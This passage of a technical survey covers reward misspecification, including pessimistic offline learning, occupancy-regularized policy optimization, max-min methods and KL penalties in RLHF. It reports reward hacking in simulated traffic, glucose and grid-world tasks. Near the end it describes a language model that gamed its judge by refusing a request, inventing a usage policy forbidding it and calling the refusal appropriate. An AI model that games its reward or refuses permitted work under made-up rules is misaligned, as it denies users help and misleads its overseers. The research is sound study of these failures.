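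Cloning fails because it considers one step at a time. Each step toward the lava is a common action in the data, and a cloning agent does not account for whether the recorded trajectories continue afterwards. The pessimistic agent does account for this, which is why Li and colleagues describe its survival instinct as long-term behavior.

### The constrained problem

The same reasoning applies beyond grids. Let *r̃* be the recorded reward, which may be wrong. Let *c*(*s*, *a*) be 1 if the pair of state *s* and action *a* is outside the support of the data, and 0 otherwise. Write *V*_r̃(π) for the expected discounted return of policy π under *r̃*, and *V*_c(π) for its expected discounted number of steps outside the support. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves this problem:

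maximize *V*_r̃(π) subject to *V*_c(π) ≤ 0

The learner finds the best policy under the recorded reward among those that stay within the states and actions covered by the data. The algorithm does not need an explicit constraint to do this.

The proof starts from what pessimism guarantees. The data reveal nothing about rewards outside the support, so a pessimistic learner has to do well under every reward function that agrees with *r̃* on the data, including those that are very negative elsewhere. One of these is *r̃* − λ*c*, which charges λ for each step outside. Let π† be the best policy that stays inside, and π̂ the learned policy. If π̂ falls short of π† by at most ε under this reward, then

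*V*_r̃(π̂) − λ*V*_c(π̂) ≥ *V*_r̃(π†) − ε

because π† never pays the charge. The charge is never negative, so π̂ also comes within ε of π† under the recorded reward. And if rewards lie between −1 and 1, two returns can differ by at most 2/(1 − γ), which gives

*V*_c(π̂) ≤ (2/(1 − γ) + ε) / λ

This simplifies the paper's argument, but it shows how much pessimism the guarantee can require. With γ = 0.99 and a small ε, keeping the expected number of outside steps near 0.01 takes a λ of about 20,000, which is 20,000 times the largest recorded reward.

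Li and colleagues prove this kind of guarantee for ATAC, PSPI and several other algorithms, but not for CQL or IQL. The theory also assumes that the optimizer can find a policy that stays in the data, which may be hard in practice.

### Positive data bias

The connection between the recorded reward and the true one comes from the data. If every policy that stays in the data's support is close to optimal under the true reward, then the learned policy is too, whatever the recorded reward was. Li and colleagues call this a positive data bias. Their formal definition is slightly weaker, requiring only that the policies solving the constrained problem for a class of possible recorded rewards lose little true return. The data must also cover an optimal policy.

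Data from an optimal policy is positively biased, since only optimal behavior stays within the data. Another source of positive bias is length bias, which means that longer recorded episodes are better ones. This often happens when someone stops an episode as soon as it goes wrong, and it can make even poor data useful. Data can also be positively biased if the recorded reward ranks the policies that stay within the data in the same order as the true reward, even if the two rewards disagree elsewhere.

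Data from a good demonstrator do not always qualify. Suppose a driver brakes at 999 of 1,000 red lights and runs the other one. Cloning would copy that mistake about once in a thousand lights. In the theory, though, that one mistake puts running a red light inside the data's support, so a learner with a negated reward could do it every time. Practical algorithms usually penalize rare actions as well as absent ones, which helps, but the guarantee applies only to actions outside the support.

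To estimate the bias of a dataset, Li and colleagues train an algorithm on all three wrong rewards and measure the true return of each policy. They then compute

estimated bias = best return / max(best return − lowest of the three returns, 0)

Taking 100 as the best return, the estimate is 100 divided by the amount ATAC's lowest score falls short of 100. On the half-trained hopper data, the lowest score is 91.5, so the estimate is 100/8.5, or about 12. On the hopper's training records, the lowest score is 48.1 and the estimate is 1.9. On the expert hopper data, all three scores exceed 100, so the estimate is infinite.

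The estimate depends on the algorithm as well as the data. On the same expert hopper data, CQL's lowest score was 0.7, which gives an estimate of about 1. Three wrong rewards also cannot represent every reward a designer might write by mistake. Computing the estimate requires the true reward, so it is more useful for checking a benchmark than for deciding whether to trust a new system.

### Safe data, wide data and misleading data

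If a dataset contains only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within it, a pessimistic learner should rarely reach an unsafe state. Li and colleagues tested this on 16 datasets from SafetyGymnasium, a set of simulated navigation tasks with hazards. They used safety labels to delete every transition that carried a safety cost, then trained ATAC on the rest with no further safety information. ATAC met the cost limit on 9 of the 16 datasets, while the best specialized method for each dataset, chosen from an existing benchmark, met it on 7. But on tasks that involve driving in circles, ATAC's costs were up to six times the limit.

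More varied data weaken the protection. The hopper's training records contain many kinds of behavior, including some very good runs. With the true reward, ATAC scored 101.5 on these records and 84.8 on the half-trained policy's data. With the negated reward, it scored 48.1 and 91.5, respectively. A learner that can recognize good policies can find better ones in the more varied dataset, but more bad policies also stay within that data. A designer who doubts the reward may therefore prefer a narrower dataset, despite the usual advice to collect data that are as varied as possible.

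Data can also be biased in the wrong direction. In the key-and-lava grid, suppose the recordings had stopped at the key, so the data didn't show that the agent could stay there, while the lava episodes had run for all 20 steps. With the true reward and the same penalty of −10, the key route would score 0.92 − 10 = −9.08 and the lava route −1.19, so the agent would walk into the lava even though its reward was correct.

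Such recording choices are easy to overlook. In Meta-World, Li and colleagues ended each successful episode with a marker that the learner treats as staying at the goal forever. They say that the original environment, where every episode lasts 500 steps whether or not the arm succeeds, generally has no positive bias. They also warn that a pessimistic learner may reproduce social biases in its data, and that relabeling the rewards would not easily correct them.

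### Preference learning and later tests

Researchers who learn rewards from human comparisons had already found the same effect. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, replaced D4RL rewards with zeros or with the dataset's average reward. On the half-trained hopper data, one algorithm's return rose from 1,152 with the true reward to 1,193 with the average reward. In a medium-sized maze, where the recorded agent had traveled between random goals, the return fell from 134.6 to about 30 with the average reward and 35 with zeros. Staying within the maze data doesn't show which goal the designer wants. Shin and colleagues also showed that with zero rewards their algorithm is the same as cloning. This explains its success on expert data but not the gains over cloning that Li and colleagues found.

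The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reward Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024), which tested IQL with the same three wrong rewards on eight new Meta-World datasets, recorded while agents were still learning each task. Success averaged 86% with the true reward, 10% with zeros, 9% with random rewards and 0.3% with negated ones. In the box-closing task, success fell from 93% to below 1% under every wrong reward. On Li and colleagues' dataset for the same task, IQL's success had fallen from 58% with the true reward to 54% with zeros and 23% with the negated reward.

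Choi and colleagues did not retune IQL for each reward, so this was not a controlled comparison. They also wanted datasets on which wrong rewards fail, so their results show that the protection can disappear but not how often it does. Still, datasets that mix good and bad attempts are realistic, and on theirs there was almost no protection.

Later researchers have mostly treated the effect as a nuisance in benchmarks. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses datasets on which a learner cannot succeed with random or constant rewards, and *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) tests mainly outside D4RL to avoid the problem. The concern is reasonable, because in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), reward models that differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences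 led to similar policies across 12 D4RL tasks. The survival instinct could be part of the reason, though the paper does not attribute the result to it.

In simulated emergency braking for pedestrians, *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) found that reward labels of zero hurt IQL and CQL far more than BPPO, which improves on a cloned policy in small steps. The paper attributes the difference to the way IQL and CQL build each value estimate on later ones, so that errors from the zero labels can compound.

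Emerson, James and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Blood Glucose Control*, used a version of TD3+BC to train insulin controllers for simulated patients with diabetes. They first trained a policy on an established measure of health risk, then tuned it to a patient's preferences while penalizing any departure from the first policy's doses. The penalty is meant to stop misguided or even adversarial feedback from making the doses dangerous, and they report that their results held up under labeling errors. The protection depends on the first policy being safe, and that policy was trained on a reward they already trusted.

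## Penalizing departures from the states a base policy visits

A penalty on doses, like the one in Emerson and colleagues' insulin controller, can fail to account for how small changes add up, so Laidlaw and colleagues prefer to penalize departures in the states a policy reaches. Their agent can practice in a simulator, so it has more data than an offline learner, but the reward it collects there is a proxy. The designer also has a base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving, that performs acceptably but could be improved.

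### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Reward hacking is hard to define because a bad result can come from either a reasonable proxy that failed under optimization or a reward that was bad from the start, such as the true reward with its sign accidentally reversed. Under an earlier definition, a proxy was safe from hacking only if it equaled the true reward up to scaling, which almost no real proxy does.

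Laidlaw and colleagues look instead at the states and actions the base policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them. A reward function counts as a proxy if its correlation *r* with the true reward over these visits is positive. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

In one traffic simulator, average speed correlates with the true reward, a short average commute, as long as people drive normally. A self-driving car trained on average speed alone learned to stop on the on-ramp. Highway traffic then moved quickly because nobody merged, while the cars behind the stopped car waited forever.

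A learned reward can also meet the definition. If its mean squared error on the states the base policy visits is at most 10% of the true reward's variance on those states, its correlation with the true reward there is at least 0.9.

### A lower bound on the true improvement

Let the gains be the new policy's average reward per step minus the base policy's, each measured in standard deviations of that reward over the base policy's visits. Write χ² for the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

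true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × [proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)]

Suppose the correlation is 0.6 and a policy gains 2 standard deviations of proxy reward. If χ² is 5, the square-root term in the bound is 1.79 and the true gain is at least 0.35. If χ² is 9, the term is 2.4 and the bound is −0.67, so the policy may be worse than the base policy. The bound crosses zero when χ² is 6.25.

The proof starts by rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the base policy's visits. The leftover, defined as the proxy minus *r* times the true reward, then has mean 0 and variance 1 − *r*² under the base policy. Under the new policy, its average is the proxy gain minus *r* times the true gain. That average can be large only if the new policy spends more time where the leftover is high. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at most the leftover's standard deviation times √χ². Rearranging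 gives the bound.

Despite the factor 1/*r*, a worse proxy doesn't guarantee a larger gain, because the proxy gain can never exceed √χ². A proxy gain of 2 therefore requires a divergence of at least 4, and with a correlation of 0.6 the bound is then at most 0.67. For weak correlations, the bound is at most about *r*/2 times √χ².

To use the bound, the agent maximizes

average proxy reward − λ√χ², where λ = σ√(1 − *r*²)

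and σ is the proxy's standard deviation over the base policy's visits. The base policy pays no penalty, so any policy that scores higher than it on this objective also has a higher true reward. This holds only if the new policy stays within the base policy's support.

There may be no such policy, even when improvement is possible. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' examples, the base policy divides its time equally among three situations. Their proxy rewards are 1, 0 and −1, and their true rewards are 1, −1 and 0, which gives a correlation of 0.5. The agent can replace the second situation with the first but can't avoid the third. Always making this replacement raises the true reward by 0.82 standard deviations, yet the bound is −0.60. The correlation alone can't justify the replacement, because true rewards of 0, 1 and −1 would have the same correlation with the proxy, and the replacement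 would then lower the true reward.

### Small changes in dose, large changes in glucose

A penalty on actions can miss the problem, as a simplified example shows. A patient's glucose starts in the healthy range. Under the base policy, it leaves that range with probability 0.01 at each step and never returns. A policy that uses slightly less insulin raises the probability to 0.02. With a discount factor of 0.99, the share of time in the healthy range falls from 50% to 34%.

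If each probability is the chance of choosing a low dose, the average KL divergence between the two policies' actions is 0.0013. The KL divergence between the states they visit is 0.057, more than 40 times as large. With a discount factor of 0.999 and probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002, the healthy share falls by about as much, but the divergence between actions is a tenth as large.

Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar example to prove a general result about penalties that increase with the average divergence between action distributions, for a broad family of divergences that includes KL and chi-squared. For any such penalty and any correlation below 1, there is an environment where the proxy has that correlation with the true reward, and some policy improves the penalized objective but has a lower true reward than the base policy. A designer could tune the penalty's weight to one environment,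 but no fixed weight prevents this in all of them.

The two kinds of penalty are the same for a chatbot that answers a single prompt, since its answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the difference to matter for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

### Estimating the divergence with a classifier

Action probabilities can be read directly from a policy, but how often it visits each state in a complex simulator can't be calculated exactly. Laidlaw and colleagues instead estimate the ratio of the new policy's visit frequency to the base policy's, using a discriminator, a neural network trained to distinguish the two policies' state-action pairs. If the new policy visits a pair three times as often, a perfect discriminator gives a probability of 0.75 that the pair came from the new policy, and the odds, 0.75/0.25, equal the ratio of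 3. Averaging the ratio minus 1 over the new policy's visits gives χ².

The algorithm, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO), repeats four steps. It runs both policies, updates the discriminator, subtracts (λ/√χ²) × ratio from the reward of each visited state-action pair, and improves the policy with a standard reinforcement learning method. With λ = 0.8 and χ² = 5, the penalty is 1.1 for a pair that the new policy visits three times as often as the base policy, and 7.2 for one it visits 20 times as often.

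Large ratios make training unstable, so the algorithm caps the penalty per step and drops the top and bottom 1% of values when it estimates χ². Without the cap, training failed with numerical errors. Making the cap ten times larger or smaller had little effect on the results. But the largest ratios belong to the least familiar states, so these safeguards also weaken the penalty where it is most important to the theory.

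### Five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on traffic and four other problems:

- In a pandemic simulator, the policy sets the level of lockdown. The proxy omits the political cost of some decisions. The base policy imitates a mixture of hand-written rules and strategies that governments used during COVID-19.
- In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, the true reward is a standard measure of health risk, while the proxy emphasizes the cost of insulin. The base policy imitates a conventional feedback controller.
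- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes. The proxy also pays it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. The base policy is a policy trained on the true reward with 10% random actions added.
- A language model with 1.4 billion parameters learns from a reward model with 70 million. A reward model with 8 billion parameters stands in for the true reward.

In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and optimizing it without a penalty produced reward hacking. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, at the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.

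| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| KL on states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | 7.07 |
| Chi-squared on states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
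| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward, no penalty | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The advantage of penalizing states is clearest for glucose. There, penalizing actions prevented the disaster but left the patient slightly worse off than the base policy did, while penalizing states and actions achieved 86% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. In traffic, penalizing actions already achieved about 70%, and the chi-squared penalty on states alone did worse. Penalizing states therefore helps, but not equally in every environment. For glucose, what the penalty compared mattered more than which divergence it used, while for the tomatoes both mattered.

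The pandemic results show that staying near a mediocre base policy limits improvement. Training on the true reward improved the score by 9.6 points, while training with the best penalty improved it by only 2.0.

The language model answers single prompts, so the only choice was which divergence to penalize. The base model scored 16.37, the KL penalty raised this to 16.81, and the chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94. The median win rates against the base model's answers were 51.5% with the KL penalty and 52.8% with the chi-squared penalty. Both gains are small, but the chi-squared penalty was more reliable. Its win rate stayed between 52% and 54% in all five runs, whereas one run with the KL penalty fell to 12%.

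These scores are probably optimistic, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose each penalty strength using the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have. The choice matters a good deal, since for glucose, only three of the seven strengths they tried for the chi-squared penalty on states and actions beat the base policy. Those three spanned a fivefold range.

The strongest of the seven set λ equal to σ. In theory this is safe at any correlation, because √(1 − *r*²) never exceeds 1, and the agent can at best match the base policy's score on the objective. Yet the trained policy's true reward was −113.3, well below the base policy's −72.6. The failure presumably comes from errors in the estimated divergence or from the optimizer, so choosing the most cautious setting isn't enough to get the theoretical protection.

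### Planning for the worst correlated reward

Liu and colleagues start from the same definition of a proxy but solve for the worst case exactly. They consider every reward that has correlation *r* with the proxy and the same mean and standard deviation under the base policy. Their method, which they call max-min, picks the policy that does best when each policy is judged by the reward in this set that is worst for it.

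They find the opponent's choice with Lagrange multipliers, but a geometric picture gives the same answer. The new policy changes how often the agent visits each state-action pair. Part of this change lines up with the proxy, and its size is the proxy gain. The size of the rest is √(χ² − proxy gain²). The correlation fixes how the true reward responds to the first part, and the opponent can turn the remaining variation in the reward entirely against the second part. Therefore

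worst-case true gain = *r* × proxy gain − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

In the earlier example, with correlation 0.6 and a proxy gain of 2, the bound is 1.2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.40 at a divergence of 5 and 1.2 − 0.8 × √5 = −0.59 at a divergence of 9. The earlier bounds were 0.35 and −0.67.

Liu and colleagues present their method as giving a stronger guarantee, and its numbers are exact. But for any policy with a positive proxy gain, both formulas are zero at the same divergence (6.25 in this example), so they agree on which policies are certain to improve on the base policy. They can still disagree on which of those policies is best, because the max-min formula doesn't penalize the part of the change that lines up with the proxy. At the minimum divergence of 4, the max-min formula guarantees a true gain of 1.2, compared with 0.67 under the earlier bound.

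A second version, called linear max-min, assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with nonnegative weights. This rules out many strange rewards, and the designer can see from the opponent's weights which features make the policy most vulnerable. For the max-min policy in traffic, the opponent put nearly all the weight on headway, the distance between vehicles.

### What the max-min experiments found

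Liu and colleagues reran the five environments with ORPO, a version of ORPO with a better-trained discriminator, and their own methods. Their traffic reward also includes acceleration and headway, so its scale differs from the one above. The average true rewards were:

| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79.7 | 5.96 | 15.97 |
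| ORPO | −666 | −12.84 | −49.7 | 9.10 | 16.51 |
| ORPO, better discriminator | −799 | −11.06 | −48.3 | 7.96 | – |
| Max-min | −750 | −11.01 | −48.2 | 8.24 | 16.32 |
| Linear max-min | −675 | −9.90 | – | – | – |

On the true reward, max-min beat ORPO in two environments and lost in three, which is respectable because Liu and colleagues did not use the true reward to choose their settings. The methods differed more in the worst case, where max-min's return in traffic was −268 standard deviations and ORPO's was about −19,600. When Liu and colleagues sampled 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlation levels, max-min had the highest average return and the lowest variance over much of the range in both traffic and the pandemic.

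Every reward in the set averages 0 under the base policy, so its worst-case return is exactly 0. All the trained policies, including the max-min policies, had negative worst-case returns over the full set of correlated rewards. By this measure, the designer would have done better to keep the base policy. The trained policies did improve the true reward, but the theory doesn't guarantee that improvement.

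Linear max-min reached worst cases of 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic when the opponent could use only the features in the proxy. When the opponent could use the true reward's features, which include commute time and political cost, the worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17. Like feature matching and inverse reward design, linear max-min does not extend its protection to features that the designer left out.

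### When the discriminator misses a new state

In theory, an infinite penalty keeps the agent out of states the base policy never visits. Liu and colleagues found that ORPO policies entered such states anyway. The discriminator received only a few updates per round of training, so it lagged behind the changing policy and assigned moderate ratios to new states.

In the traffic environment, training the discriminator for longer cut the share of time that ORPO spent in states and actions the base policy never visited from 0.038% to 0.018%, and max-min reduced the measured share to zero. In the tomato world, which is small enough to count visits directly, the share was 0.025% for ORPO, 0.003% for ORPO with the better discriminator, and 0.001% for max-min. Even 0.001% could matter if the state visited were catastrophic.

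A more accurate discriminator did not always improve the true reward. It lowered ORPO's score in the traffic and tomato environments, and Liu and colleagues do not settle why. In the pandemic and glucose simulators, the discriminator found no policy reaching states that the base policy had not visited. Liu and colleagues suspect that the discriminator may have been undertrained or unable to recognize rare events, so this result is weak evidence that the policies stayed within the states the base policy visits.

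More training can't solve the problem completely, because the discriminator learns from a finite sample. A state that the base policy reaches in one trajectory out of 10,000 has a 90% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000 trajectories. If it is absent, the discriminator can't distinguish it from a state the base policy never reaches, even though the reward may be well understood in one and not at all in the other. Liu and colleagues prove that the average error in the ratio shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the error can take 16 times as much data. Their proof also requires the ratio to stay within fixed limits, which excludes states the base policy never visits.

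### Choosing the correlation

Both methods depend on a correlation, *r*, that the designer doesn't know. Liu and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose the one with the best worst-case return. This is more realistic than choosing by the true reward, but the worst-case returns aren't directly comparable across values of *r*. A higher assumed correlation leaves the opponent fewer rewards to choose from, so a policy with a positive proxy gain gets a better worst-case return even if its behavior doesn't change. For glucose, this procedure chose *r* = 0.9, which gave a true reward of −48.2 thousand, while *r* = 0.8 would have given −33.3 thousand.

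For glucose, every assumed correlation *r* up to 0.6 produced a policy worse than the base policy, with true rewards from −95.9 to −169.3 thousand. In theory, assuming too low a correlation should be safe, since it only adds to the rewards the agent has to hedge against. But here too, training failed to find a policy as good on the objective as the base policy. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value, around 0.3 or 0.4, which worked well in traffic and with the tomatoes but would have been a bad choice for glucose.

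They also propose measuring the correlation. The designer would obtain true rewards for a sample of the base policy's visits, perhaps by asking people, and compute a confidence interval. With 100 independent samples and an estimated correlation of 0.6, the 95% interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.71. For the policy with a proxy gain of 2 and a divergence of 5, the worst-case true gain then lies between 0.03 and 0.72. Successive states in a trajectory are similar, so a real study would need many more than 100 samples. Measuring the correlation seems the most sensible of their suggestions, though they didn't test it. They also suggest, again without testing, choosing the policy whose largest shortfall across all possible correlations is smallest.

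### Which reward errors a penalty covers

The link between penalties and worst-case rewards also holds beyond the correlation-based case. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) prove in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* that applying any convex penalty to the occupancy measure is equivalent to playing a game against an opponent who changes the reward. The opponent is penalized for moving away from the given reward, and the penalty on the occupancy measure determines by how much. The policy that is best under the occupancy penalty is also optimal for the reward the opponent chooses. This result covers both ORPO and max-min, because √χ² and the max-min penalty are convex in the occupancy measure.

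Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) work out the opponent's options for several penalties in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*. Let Δ(*a*) be the amount by which the proxy overstates the reward of action *a* in some state, and let *q*(*a*) be the base policy's probability of that action. A KL penalty on actions with weight α covers all errors that satisfy

sum over actions of *q*(*a*) × exp(Δ(*a*)/α) ≤ 1

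in every state. For any true reward within this set, the policy's true return is at least its proxy return minus the penalty. A larger α covers more errors, but the guaranteed return is usually lower.

If the proxy overstates every action in a state by the same amount, the left side is above 1 however large α is. The set therefore contains no reward that makes a whole state worse than it is under the proxy. This helps explain the glucose results. The proxy's main error was to undervalue healthy glucose, which is a property of the state, whatever dose the policy gives next. The opponent can lower the reward for one action only by raising the reward for another in the same state. Brekelmans and colleagues show this in a grid world where an agent earns 5 for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. Next to the pill, the opponent lowers the reward for moving toward it and raises the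 reward for moving toward the water, until the agent is indifferent.

With a KL penalty on the occupancy measure, the sum runs over all states and actions, so the opponent can lower the reward of an entire state as long as it raises rewards elsewhere. ORPO's penalty covers a set that is easier to describe, namely every error with mean zero and standard deviation at most λ under the base policy. The leftover in the proof of the lower bound is one such error.

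The covered errors differ most for rare outcomes. In the earlier comparison of the two divergences, the new policy produced a rare outcome half the time. With both weights set to 1, the worst covered error in that case overstates the rare outcome's reward by:

| Base policy's probability of the rare outcome | KL penalty | ORPO's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.0001 | 8.5 | 100 |

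If a designer fears that the proxy overstates the reward for a one-in-10,000 outcome by 50, ORPO's penalty needs a weight of 0.5 and the KL penalty about 5.9. At those weights, producing a one-in-ten outcome half the time would incur a penalty of 0.67 under ORPO and 3.0 under KL. A KL penalty strong enough to guard against rare hazards therefore also discourages fairly ordinary changes. This supports Laidlaw and colleagues' preference for chi-squared when the proxy is most likely to fail in rare situations. The case is weaker if the proxy's errors are about as large in common situations as in rare ones.

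The guarantee holds even if the base policy is poor. Brekelmans and colleagues point out that if the base policy chooses actions uniformly at random, the KL penalty becomes the entropy bonus that many algorithms use to encourage exploration. But the guarantee is useful only if the reward errors it covers resemble the ones designers make, which the mathematics can't establish.

*Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) shows that planning against an opponent who chooses the reward separately in each state can take as little computation as planning with a policy penalty, because the agent doesn't have to solve for the worst reward at every step. But the paper also shows that a policy penalty covers only errors in the reward. If the simulator is wrong about how insulin affects glucose, the agent also needs a penalty that depends on the estimated values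 of later states.

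## The KL penalty in training language models

Developers who train language models on learned rewards have the same problem as the designers in the earlier cases. The reward is fairly reliable for the kinds of answers people have judged and much less reliable for others. As a safeguard, developers usually add a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalized problem has an exact solution, which shows that the penalty is weak against rare answers with large reward errors. Since 2025, several published methods for training reasoning models have dropped the penalty.

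### Learning from comparisons

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers begin with a model that they have trained on a large body of text and then on examples of good answers. This starting model is the base policy. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that

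P(a person prefers answer 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(score 2 − score 1))

A lead of one point then means a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of three points means 95%. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to maximize

average score − β × KL(new model, starting model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, analyze this as a single decision, in which the prompt is the state and the whole answer is the action. They note that maximizing the score alone would be a mistake even apart from hacking. For example, a model that maximizes a safety score tends to refuse every request.

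### The best policy under the penalty

For a given prompt, let π₀(*a*) be the starting model's probability of answer *a* and *r*(*a*) its score. Define

π\*(*a*) = π₀(*a*) × exp(*r*(*a*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives *r*(*a*) = β log(π\*(*a*)/π₀(*a*)) + β log *Z*. Substituting this into the objective for any policy π cancels the π₀ terms and leaves

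β log *Z* − β × KL(π, π\*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is π\*. Under π\*, the odds between any two answers are the starting model's odds multiplied by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference between their scores.

Suppose an odd response has probability 0.001 under the starting model and an erroneous score of 10, while all other responses score 0. With β = 1, its weight is 0.001 × e¹⁰, or about 22, against 0.999 for all other responses combined, so its new probability is about 0.96. The average score is then 9.6 and the penalty is 6.4, so the score minus the penalty is higher than under the starting model. With β = 2, the new probability is about 0.13, and lowering it to 0.01 requires a β of about 4.3.

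A penalty that strong also prevents most of the improvement that training is meant to produce. Suppose a good answer to another prompt starts with probability 0.1 and correctly scores one point more than the other answers. Training raises its probability to 0.23 with β = 1, but only to 0.12 with β = 4.3.

### Scores without a zero point

The penalty depends on how rare an answer is under the starting model, not on how well the comparisons determine that answer's score. A pessimistic learner would instead subtract a margin of error from each score, as in offline reinforcement learning. But comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so the margin of error for a single score is unlimited.

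*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives an example in which scores are linear in two features and the only two answers have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Both answers have the same amount of the first feature, so comparing them gives information only about the second feature's weight. The uncertainty about either answer's score is therefore unlimited, however many comparisons there are. Subtracting one answer's features from those of both answers removes the first feature and makes the uncertainty finite. The subtracted answer serves as a zero point, as in inverse reward design, and without one the theory gives no useful guarantee here.

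Xiong and colleagues say that a typical reference is the average features of the starting model's responses, which gives the starting model a score of zero. In one of the two pessimistic methods they analyze, the learner computes the uncertainty of the new model's average features relative to this reference, so the starting model has no uncertainty. Assuming that the true reward is linear in known features, they prove that the trained model's true reward is very likely to be at least as high as the starting model's, even if the comparisons cover good answers poorly.

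The other method subtracts a separate margin from each answer's score. This is easier, since any standard algorithm can use the adjusted scores, but more cautious. If half of a model's answers have one unit more of some uncertain feature than the reference and half have one unit less, the average has not moved, so the first method subtracts nothing, while the second penalizes every answer.

### How the best-fitting reward can fail

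Zhu and colleagues also construct a case where maximizing the best-fitting reward fails no matter how much data there is. The case has four possible answers and a dataset of *n* comparisons, and the true weights on the two features that matter are −1 and 0.1.

| Answer | Features | True reward | Comparisons that include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 | *n* − 1 |
| B | (1, 0) | −1 | *n* |
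| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0 |

All but one of the comparisons are between A and B, and they reveal only the second weight. The learner's only information about the first weight comes from a single comparison of B with C. People's choices are noisy, so B wins 27% of the time. When it does, the best-fitting first weight is positive, and the learner picks A or B, which are at least one point worse than D. More comparisons of A with B do not help. Zhu and colleagues prove that this learner's expected loss never falls below 0.1, whereas a pessimistic learner's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*.

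The pessimistic learner in their proof uses zero features as its reference point, which corresponds to answer C. D differs from C only in the second feature, whose weight is well known, while A and B differ from C in the first. The learner therefore chooses D, or stays with C until it has enough data.

This success depends on the reference. Zhu and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, using the most common features in the data as the reference, which here are those of B. C and D both differ from B in the poorly known first feature, so the learner stays with A or B. It is still guaranteed to do about as well as the reference, but B is the worst of the four answers.

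Zhu and colleagues think their analysis supports penalizing a language model for moving away from its starting point, because the penalty keeps the model to answers that the data cover. This is reasonable when the starting model wrote the compared answers, but less so when other models wrote them, because the comparisons may then lack answers that the starting model often gives.

### Over-optimization

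In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton described what happens when a model is optimized too strongly against a learned reward. To save money, they used a "gold" reward model instead of human judges to supply preferences. They trained proxy reward models on those preferences and optimized against the proxies. The gold reward rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem. Many later experiments use the same setup.

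Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured one cause directly. They collected the answers a model produced during training and checked whether each contained a token (a word or piece of a word) that their model of the reward data did not support in that context. The proxy's preference matched the gold model's 75.9% of the time for answers without such tokens and 58.1% of the time for answers with them, where guessing would give 50%. The share of answers with unsupported tokens grew during training, so the model was moving toward answers on which the proxy did little better than guessing.

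A stronger judge does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to imitate it. Models trained against judges that scored without reasoning showed the familiar rise and fall in the gold judge's ratings, while those trained against judges that reasoned before scoring received very high ratings from the gold judge as well.

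But one of those models, with 8 billion parameters, earned its ratings by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that prohibited it, and then declaring the refusal appropriate. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, it beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark. Because a model trained against a proxy can also learn to exploit flaws that the gold judge shares, a rising gold score is weaker evidence of success than it once seemed.

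### Heavy-tailed reward errors

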